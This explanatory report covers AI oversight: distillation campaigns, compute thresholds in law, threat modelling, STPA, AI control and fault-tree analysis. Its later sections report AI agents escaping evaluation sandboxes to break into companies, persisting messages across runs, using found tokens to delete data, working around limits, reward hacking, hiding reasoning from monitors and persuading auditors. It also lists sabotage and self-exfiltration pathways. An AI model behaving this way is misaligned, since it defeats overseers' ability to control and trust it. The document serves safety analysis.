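The three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. An engineer at the payroll company who sends 30 requests a day would reach 700 in about five weeks of work. Usage varied widely between accounts, but the average shows why a reviewer who looks at one account at a time might see nothing odd. The requests could also look ordinary, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Tens of thousands of variations on such a request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the campaigns.

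Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, based on technical records and, in some cases, on what other companies saw. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Anthropic competes with them and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It also says the developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but a count of exchanges can't establish that. Testing the claim would require comparing a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them.

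Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student trained on useful coding answers gets few examples of refusals, and the teacher's classifiers aren't part of its answers. The student's developer could add its own safeguards, though, so their absence would be partly the developer's choice.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers for this pattern of use and tools to find coordinated accounts. It tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, and shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a competing model. That will be difficult without making the answers worse for customers, since clear explanations are useful both to customers and as training data.

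Even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped any of these exchanges, because the campaigns used Claude the way customers do. Anthropic found the campaigns by monitoring aggregate use.

### How much computing makes a model "frontier"

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models there is a common approximation:

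training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in training. A model that uses 400 billion weights and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That model would be well over the European threshold and just under the Californian one. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. According to Third Way, an American think tank, the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold because of their capabilities.

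California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, the National Law Review explains. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

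### Why the same compute can mean different risk

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose they reduce it to a third every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need:

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After three years, a developer could build it without reaching even the EU's threshold. A model just below California's threshold would be as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computing today. The rate of three is hypothetical, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect on a fixed threshold.

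Small developers may not get the full benefit of new methods straight away. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Large runs can therefore keep an advantage even when everyone knows the same methods.

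Computing done when a model is used doesn't count towards either threshold. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a 500-token reply from the model with 400 billion weights takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its legal category stays the same. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

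Scaffolds widen the gap further. Some of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. An enhancement of that size would let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Distillation can have a similar effect. California's definition counts the compute used for a student model but doesn't mention the compute used for its teacher.

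### Anthropic's figures and the proposed replacements

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less training compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities.

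The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. If so, it covers the same training that California counts, and most of these models aren't "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov replies in the same thread that the statement does not rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may cover many of the models that California's misses.

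Kaplan was mainly responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In November, Pachocki had suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, because a better method gives a lower loss for the same amount of computing.

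But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
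| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their index scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but scores 12 points below o3. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

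Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift its loss by changing how it trains or how it formats the test, and that a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some support to the second objection, since its research model had earned rewards during reinforcement learning for exploiting weaknesses in its environment.

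Kaplan instead wants to combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but they are harder to agree on. A capability score depends on the tests and the scaffold, and nobody can measure it until the model exists.

### Models that stay inside the company

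A law can also fail to cover a dangerous model because nobody outside the company uses it. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each released model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

SB 53 also addresses internal use. Developers submit periodic summaries of any catastrophic risk they have found in using their models internally to the state's cybersecurity centre, and report critical safety incidents there, according to the California Department of Technology's page. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law defines critical safety incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of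 these. An intrusion by hundreds of agents into another company could therefore fall below the threshold, even though it was a good warning of something worse.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill, instead of vetoing it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack.

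In November 2026 California published recommendations that would regulate much more of companies' internal work. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent safety testing during training and development as well as deployment, wider incident reporting, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors without human input. The legislature would still have to turn much of this into law.

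In Europe, the dispute is about whether the EU's AI Act applies to the 2026 incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin wrote in August that the EU's reporting rules might not apply to OpenAI's research model. The Next Web reported that by October some lawyers were arguing that the exemption put tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's outside the Act.

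The exemption can reasonably be disputed. The agents attacked real companies, so the tests had real-world effects whatever the developers intended. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already on the market, and this makes the exemption harder to claim. OpenAI could answer that it planned a test in a sealed environment, and that an escape doesn't turn it into a real-world test.

The European Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the meaning of the exemption could matter a great deal.

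Companies can open their internal work to outsiders without waiting for a court to order it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. This would cover unreleased models, but because no law requires it, Anthropic could change its mind.

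### The case for a compute threshold

Lawmakers had good reasons to start with compute. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two. A developer with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, needs about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. It has to arrange for the chips and electricity beforehand, so it should know before training that it will cross the threshold.

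Training compute is hard to verify from outside a company. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for some of the Opus models and now thinks they probably used less than a third of that. A regulator with access to a company's records can make much better estimates, but this kind of external verification is only possible for someone the company has to let in.

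The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Capability tests come too late to tell a developer what to prepare before training. A Michigan bill drops the compute threshold and covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending, like compute, is known early, but it depends on chip prices and accounting. Any threshold will misclassify some models. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens relatively harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

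A threshold makes most sense as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a test of which are dangerous or safe. The EU's threshold works somewhat like this because the Commission can add models that fall below it. California has to rely on updating its definition, and the Department of Technology's first review is due by 1 January 2027. Kaplan's figures give the department a strong reason to recommend a change.

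### Threats that depend on weights or compute

Weights are the right thing to guard if the feared harm begins with someone getting a copy, such as an attacker who wants to use the model to design a pathogen without a classifier monitoring its use. The same is true if a model might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Once either happens, the developer loses nearly every chance to intervene, so it makes sense to spend a lot on preventing the first copy.

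Compute is the right thing to monitor if people want to slow the development of more capable models. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even after all the gains from better algorithms. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their chip use and let auditors check the records. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. The logs would cover internal models as well as released ones. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough against a company that wants to cheat, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

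A secret project could train a model outside the logged data centres. backslashN worries that if leading models need less than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough to train dangerous ones. Nesov is less pessimistic. He guesses that matching the first version of Fable would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods, and that matching later versions would take more. How long monitoring large data centres can prevent a secret project therefore depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require and how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount.

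## Tracing how harm could happen and where it could be stopped

Protecting the weights helps against someone who wants to copy a model, but not against a fraudster who emails the payroll company a fake invoice. People have to decide what they fear before they can decide what to oversee. A threat model records that decision, and it is most useful for placing oversight when it divides the feared event into pathways, each a sequence of steps that ends in harm. A step where someone could prevent, detect or stop the harm is a control point.

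A team can look for gaps in its oversight with this procedure:

1. Name the harm, precisely enough that people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. List who or what could cause it.
3. Write each pathway as a series of steps.
4. Mark the part of the system that each step passes through, such as the model, the scaffold or the permissions.
5. Find the control points.
6. Name who can act at each one.
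7. Record what somebody already watches, and how often.

The result is a list of control points that nobody watches, or that somebody watches too rarely to help. The procedure starts with the harm because a team that starts with its existing tests will mostly think of harms those tests measure. Singapore AISI suggests two questions that suit the last stage: which risks do the current guardrails leave unaddressed, and which would emerge if the guardrails failed? The second is easy to skip because a control point that already has a safeguard seems to need no more work.

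### An office agent that pays bills

Suppose the payroll company gives its accounts department an office agent. The agent reads the inbox where suppliers send their invoices, answers routine questions, and can pay bills of up to $10,000 each from the company's bank account. Once a month a bookkeeper compares the agent's payments with the bank statement. The company fears paying money it doesn't owe, and it can think of three possible causes: fraud by an outsider, an honest error by the agent, and a model with harmful aims of its own.

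In the fraud pathway, someone sends an invoice in the name of the company's real furniture supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks.

| Step | Part of the system | Possible safeguard | Who can act | Watched now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fake invoice arrives | Deployment context | A filter that checks who really sent an email | IT department | Yes |
| The scaffold adds the email to the prompt | Scaffold | A label marking the text as coming from an outsider | The agent's vendor | Nobody has asked |
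| The model believes the invoice and requests a payment | Model | Training to question new bank details | Model provider | Yes, in tests before release |
| The scaffold sends the payment order to the bank | Permissions | A rule that only a person can change a supplier's bank details | Accounts department | No |
| The fraudster withdraws the money | Deployment context | A daily check of payments | Bookkeeper | Once a month |

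The company has a filter, a tested model and a bookkeeper, but nothing controls where the agent can send a payment. The bookkeeper's check comes up to a month late, after the money is gone. The fourth column also shows which gaps the company can close by itself. It can't retrain the model, but it could probably introduce the rule about bank details within days.

In the honest error, a supplier sends an invoice and, two weeks later, a reminder with the same invoice attached, and the agent pays both. The sender is genuine and the bank details are correct, so neither the email filter nor the rule about bank details would stop the second payment. To stop it, the company needs payment software that compares each invoice number with earlier payments. An honest supplier will normally return the money, so the company also has more time to find the mistake, and the monthly check that was useless against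 fraud may be good enough.

A model with harmful aims could act without an email to prompt it. Suppose it wants money to rent computers that nobody controls. It could invent a supplier and write a convincing invoice. The agent's own explanation of the payment would be worthless as evidence, and a second copy of the model couldn't be relied on to review the payment because it might share the aim. The company needs records that the agent can't edit and a person to check that new suppliers exist. The model provider also has to look for such aims and train them away, because the company can't.

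| Safeguard | Outside fraud | Invoice paid twice | Model with harmful aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Only a person can add a supplier or change bank details | Helps | No effect | Helps |
| Software compares invoices with earlier payments | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Daily check against the bank's own records | Helps if the bank can still recall the money | Helps | Helps limit the loss |
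| Provider tests the model's intentions | No effect | No effect | Helps if the model behaves the same way in tests |

A company that asked only whether the model was safe would miss most of what this table lists. Choosing which safeguard to add first also requires knowing how likely each pathway is and what each safeguard costs.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson, who distinguishes reliability from safety, has developed a more formal way to find such gaps, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). She and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook. STPA treats harm as the result of inadequate control over a process, which can occur even if every part works as designed. Engineers use it in aviation, car making, rail and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages.

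Analysts begin by identifying losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards that can lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For the office agent, one hazard is that it can pay a bank account that no person has confirmed. This hazard exists even before any fraudster has written to the company. Reversing it gives the requirement that the agent must not be able to pay an unconfirmed account.

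The second stage is to draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders, to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. In the payroll company, the head of accounts sets the agent's payment limit, the agent sends orders to the bank, and the bank sends statements to the bookkeeper, who can suspend the agent. The diagram would show that the head of accounts gets no information about the payments until the bookkeeper's monthly report, and so sets the limit knowing little about recent payments.

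Next, analysts ask how each order could be unsafe. STPA has four standard questions for this. Applied to the bookkeeper's power to suspend the agent, they give:

- **The order is missing.** She doesn't suspend the agent although it is paying a fraudster.
- **The order itself does harm.** She suspends the agent on the day a tax payment is due, and the company pays a penalty.
- **The order comes at the wrong time.** She suspends the agent after the money has gone.
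- **The order lasts for the wrong time.** She lets the agent resume before anyone has found the cause.

In the last stage, analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen. The bookkeeper may believe she needs her manager's permission. The statement may show only daily totals. The suspension may block new orders but let through the ones already waiting at the bank. One type of cause that analysts using STPA look for is a controller's mistaken picture of what it controls, as when the operators at Three Mile Island thought the relief valve had closed.

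### What the analysis found in an imagined AI company

Mylius tried the method on an AI company that uses an agent it does not fully trust to run experiments on confidential code. The scenario came from an earlier paper on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Other models check the agent's work for anything suspicious, and a human auditor reviews what they flag. The loss was theft of the company's intellectual property. Out of 18 hazards, Mylius chose one, that the agent sends confidential data to outsiders, and worked out four unsafe control actions in detail:

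| What goes wrong | Some of the causes |
|---|---|
| The team running the safeguards detects attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down | Pressure to finish research, and no authority to overrule research managers |
| The scaffold orders a reset of the agent's memory, but some of it survives | A software bug, and no check that the reset worked |
| The auditor approves harmful work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody reviews the auditor's decisions |
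| The agent keeps information in files from one task to the next | The designers assumed it would use files only for its current task |

A list of ways the model might misbehave could well include persuading an auditor, but it is unlikely to include a security team without the authority to stop a project, or the missing check on a memory reset. Those are faults in the organisation and in the information people receive, and no test of the model would reveal them. Mylius found that the original paper, which did not try to be exhaustive, would give more assurance if it addressed such causes. He also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

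Two of the four scenarios loosely resemble what happened at OpenAI the following year. On-call staff let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and the agents left messages in a service that outlasted their individual runs. OpenAI's staff thought the run did not need to stop, whereas Mylius imagined a team giving in to pressure. But he wrote before the incident, so hindsight can't have influenced his analysis.

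This demonstration used an imagined company, and nobody gave the same scenario to a second team without STPA, so it is unclear how much the method contributed and how much came from the analyst. Mylius says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The best practical evidence he cites is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and if Google had known about them earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, but it is hard to judge which past incidents an analysis would have prevented, and the pilot did not concern AI models.

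Companies may also find STPA slow, and it doesn't produce probabilities. Mylius replies that analysts can restrict it to the worst losses, and that probability estimates are unreliable for unprecedented events. He recommends that AI companies without a structured method start with one or two people and a single threat model, then compare the result and its cost with what they already do.

### Capabilities and affordances

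The office agent could become able to do more harm without any change to its model, for instance if somebody connected it to the bank. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) centred their proposal for auditing AI on this point in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They start from a system's effects on the world and work backwards through the causes, from its behaviour to its training, its security and the institutions around it. One of these causes is the system's affordances, the resources and opportunities in its surroundings that it can use to affect the world. These include its permissions, its tools and the number of people who use it.

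Sharkey and colleagues then classify capabilities by the affordances they need. The last column applies their terms to the office agent when it can read email but has no bank access.

| Type of capability | Meaning | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | What the system could do with any affordances at all | Pay a bill |
| Contextual | What it can do now, with the affordances it has | Read an invoice |
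| Reachable | What it can do now, plus what it could do with further affordances it can obtain from here | Sign in to an account that sends password resets to the inbox |

The example of a reachable capability is the most worrying, because a list of the agent's permissions would show only "can read email". Deleting PocketOS's live data was also a reachable capability, because its agent found a token that allowed it.

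Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand what a system can use. The payroll company would then review the agent on the day it connects the bank. A review triggered by a new model or by training compute would not happen that day, because neither has changed. They describe five kinds of audit, covering the AI system itself, security, deployment, the design of training, and governance. Each looks at different causes, so doing one does not cover the others.

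The framework also helps answer when oversight should begin. Many earlier proposals depended on the difference between training a model and deploying it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this difference matters for risk only because it roughly indicates what a system can reach, and that a system could have dangerous affordances during training too. OpenAI's unreleased research model later showed this at Hugging Face.

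The recommendation would be expensive to follow literally. A company may change its agents' permissions several times a day, and it can't commission an audit each time. Sharkey and colleagues say they put safety ahead of cost, and they had catastrophic risks in mind rather than errors like duplicate invoices. A cheaper version might require human review only when an agent gains the ability to take a new kind of irreversible action, such as paying money or deleting records, and leave smaller changes to automatic checks. That would have covered the connection to the bank, but not a forgotten token, because nobody would have proposed giving the token to the agent.

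### Anthropic's threat model of April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is a good test of whether a written threat model would have directed oversight to the right place. It assesses Claude Mythos Preview, months before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies during evaluations. The feared event is that a model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, and so raises the chance of very serious harm later. The document excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It follows six pathways:

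- The model does safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways.
- It sabotages a few important pieces of safety research.
- It hides weaknesses in code for later models to use.
- It corrupts the training data of later models.
- It copies model weights to an outside computer and operates there.
- It runs an unauthorised copy of itself inside Anthropic.

For each pathway, Anthropic considers whether the model would try and whether it would succeed, and rates the mitigating factors as weak or moderate. It concludes that the overall risk is very low but higher than for earlier models. The update gives much more detail than Brundage and colleagues found companies typically publish, and in it Anthropic openly acknowledges weaknesses in its own safeguards.

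None of the six pathways covered harm to outsiders from an evaluation environment. The document states that they concern the use of models within Anthropic. It discusses evaluations at length, but mostly as evidence about the model and hardly as places where the model could do damage. Yet it contains most of the facts that a seventh pathway would have needed:

| Step in the missing pathway | Part of the system | What the April document says |
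|---|---|---|
| The test environment has a connection it should not have | Sandbox | Sandboxes may sometimes have faults that a model this capable could use to escape |
| The model gets stuck and looks for a way around | Model | Mythos Preview occasionally ignores instructions when it meets an obstacle, even at the risk of damage |
| The model acts on another organisation's computers | Permissions | No pathway ends this way |
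| Nobody notices during the run | Monitoring | The main automated monitoring leaves out most evaluations, though Anthropic keeps records of most of them |

The document makes these statements in separate chapters. Its example of what an escaped model might do is run jobs on Anthropic's own computing clusters. Anyone who had put the four steps in one table would have had reason to ask what else a test environment was connected to. By then, the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 had already happened, though Anthropic didn't yet know.

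There are reasons to judge the omission less harshly. Anthropic was looking for routes to catastrophe, and a break-in at one company might have been too small to include. It also removed some passages from the public version, including part of the discussion of sandboxes, so its staff may have read more than outsiders can. And it did not claim that the list was complete, only that the six pathways, together with others the same safeguards would address, make up the vast majority of the relevant risk.

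The argument that similar safeguards will handle an unlisted pathway doesn't help with evaluations. Several of the six assessments rely on the automated monitoring of internal use, which did not cover most evaluations. Anyone making this argument therefore needs to check that the safeguards operate on the pathway in question.

An appendix contains a related assumption. Anthropic had a model review its training environments for anything that might teach a model to seek power, and told the reviewer that each environment was a simulation without real-world actions. That was sensible for a review of what a model learns. But a threat model should also cover whether a supposed simulation can affect the real world, and somebody has to test the connection to find out.

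### Pathways that nobody has listed

The payroll company's list is incomplete too. It leaves out a dishonest employee who tells the agent to pay a friend, and an agent that receives a genuine bill for $12,000, finds that its limit is $10,000, and pays in two instalments. That second agent worked around a restriction to finish its task, without any harmful aim or accidental error. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the same repeatedly in 2026, and someone who read about those incidents before drawing up the list would probably have thought of this case.

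Incident reports are therefore one of the best ways to find missing pathways, along with STPA's four questions and people from outside the team, but none of these can show that a list is complete. Anthropic's April document describes an exercise in which the company trained a model to put flaws into code and then ran its usual alignment audit on it. The audit missed the problem because the model misbehaved only in circumstances the audit did not include, but Anthropic's monitoring caught it. The audit had succeeded in the earlier exercises of this kind, so it isn't useless, but the company was better off with a second safeguard that didn't depend on the same guesses about when a model would misbehave.

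Some safeguards, like the circuit AECL added to the Therac-25 to cut off a dangerous beam, work even when nobody has predicted the pathway to harm. For the office agent, a $20,000 limit on total daily payments would cap the loss from fraud, a dishonest employee, and pathways nobody has imagined yet, although the company might have to arrange larger payments by hand at the end of the month.

### When training spoils a warning signal

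Even a well-chosen control point can later stop working. Many monitors check the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, because plans to cheat often appear there. If training penalises such statements, the model may learn to leave them out and still cheat. Similarly, a company that fined its bookkeeper for every error she reported would receive fewer reports and no longer know how many errors there were.

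Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a measured example. Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for reward hacking had by accident also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

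| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who counted only the words would have reported a great improvement while the problem was getting worse. The other two figures allow a rough estimate of how much worse the monitoring became. Take 100 hacks at the start, of which about 11 were silent and 89 visible in the reasoning. If hacks rose by 26% in line with the signs in the solutions, there were 126 at the end:

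silent hacks = 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

visible hacks = 126 − 46 = 80

So visible hacks fell by about a tenth while silent ones roughly quadrupled. This estimate is reliable only if the signs track real hacks. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. However, the run was small, and the size of the effect could differ in a large production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

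Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It reports in its April document that a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way these models reason, but thinks it may have made Mythos Preview better at keeping things out of its reasoning. Anthropic relies on that reasoning for much of its monitoring, so the training error is also a fault in a safeguard.

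Developers monitor models to find problems and fix them, so they can't simply ignore the results. Anthropic keeps the monitor, the test for possible fixes and the training data separate. The monitor that first detects a problem stays out of training. Staff build a simple separate test that reproduces the problem and use it to judge possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third set of situations, unlike either the test or the original case. If the monitor later stops detecting the behaviour, that is stronger evidence of a real change than if the model had been trained on the monitor's results. Anthropic took several months to fix a tendency to blackmail people in certain tests this way. The monitor also still influences training indirectly, because its findings determine which problems staff work on.

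The payroll company could run into this without training anything itself. Suppose the office agent adds a note whenever an invoice looks doubtful, the accounts staff complain about the number of notes, and the vendor trains the next version to write fewer. The notes drop from 40 a week to 5. The agent may have become better at recognising genuine invoices, or it may have stopped mentioning its doubts, and the company can't tell which from the notes. It could find out by sending both versions the same 200 old invoices, including 20 known to be fraudulent, and counting how many of the 20 each version tries to pay.

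## Calculating which safeguard deserves the next effort

The payroll company's table shows which safeguards help against which pathway, but a company that can pay for only one this month has to compare them. Engineers often do this by estimating how likely each step of a pathway is, then calculating how much each improvement would lower the total risk. The arithmetic is simple, but good estimates are hard to get, and two safeguards that look separate may depend on the same equipment.

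### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram with the feared event at the top and branches leading down to the failures that could cause it. The analyst labels a branch AND if the event above it needs all the failures below, and OR if any one of them is enough. The office agent could pay money the company doesn't owe because of fraud OR because of a duplicate invoice. The fraud succeeds only if someone sends a fake invoice AND the model treats it as genuine AND nobody confirms the new bank details.

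The analyst then estimates a probability for each failure at the bottom and calculates upwards. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND branch. At an OR branch, it is easiest to calculate the chance that none of the failures happens and subtract it from 1. If fraud succeeds in 1% of months and a duplicate payment happens in 4%, the chance of at least one of them in a month is 1 − 0.99 × 0.96, or about 5%.

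Suppose a developer tests agents in sandboxes and fears that one will break into another organisation's computers. In this invented example, three things have to happen in the same run: the agent makes a harmful attempt (probability 0.02), the sandbox has an open route to the outside (0.1), and nobody detects the attempt in time to stop it (0.5). The total risk *R* is then

*R* = 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001

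so one run in 1,000 ends in harm.

### Three measures of importance

An importance measure rates part *i* of a fault tree by changing its failure probability, *p*ᵢ, and recalculating the total risk, *R*. *R*(*p*ᵢ = 1) is the total risk if the part is certain to fail, and *R*(*p*ᵢ = 0) is the total risk if it never fails. In the example, the first part "fails" when the agent makes a harmful attempt.

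| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | *R*(*p*ᵢ = 1) − *R*(*p*ᵢ = 0) | How much does the risk depend on whether this part fails? |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | (*R* − *R*(*p*ᵢ = 0)) / *R* | What share of today's risk would disappear if this part never failed? |
| Risk achievement worth | *R*(*p*ᵢ = 1) / *R* | How many times higher would the risk be if we lost this part? |

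The developer's three parts score as follows:

| Part | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempt | 0.05 | 1 | 50 |
| Open route out | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| No timely detection | 0.002 | 1 | 2 |

Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 for every part because harm requires all three, so perfecting any one of them would remove the whole risk. The other two measures rank the harmful attempt first. Losing detection altogether would only double the risk, because detection already fails half the time.

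A developer who stopped here would probably spend the money on the model. But none of the three measures includes what the money can buy. Suppose the same sum would pay for any one of these improvements: more training, which cuts harmful attempts from 0.02 to 0.016; regular network checks, which cut open routes from 0.1 to 0.02; or a live monitor, which cuts detection failures from 0.5 to 0.1. As long as only one part changes,

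reduction in risk = Birnbaum importance × reduction in *p*ᵢ

| Improvement | Reduction in risk | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| More training | 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| Network checks | 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| Live monitor | 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

Although the model has the highest importance, training it removes only a fifth of the risk, while either of the other options removes four fifths. Training would be the best option if it could bring harmful attempts below 0.004.

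Improving the network checks and improving the monitor reduce the risk equally, so the developer has to choose between them using factors that the tree leaves out. Closing a network route works even if nobody answers an alert, while a monitor may also catch harm that comes through another route. If the developer makes both improvements and the two safeguards are independent, the risk falls to 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004, or one run in 25,000.

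### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose they aren't. All the sandboxes share one server, and the monitor gets its records of the agents' actions from the same server. With probability 0.05, a fault in this server opens a route out and also leaves the monitor with nothing to read. Harm can now happen in two ways: the agent makes an attempt while the server is faulty, or it makes an attempt while the server works but both safeguards fail separately. The risk nearly doubles:

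*R* = 0.02 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.00195

| Change | Calculation | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5) | 0.00195 |
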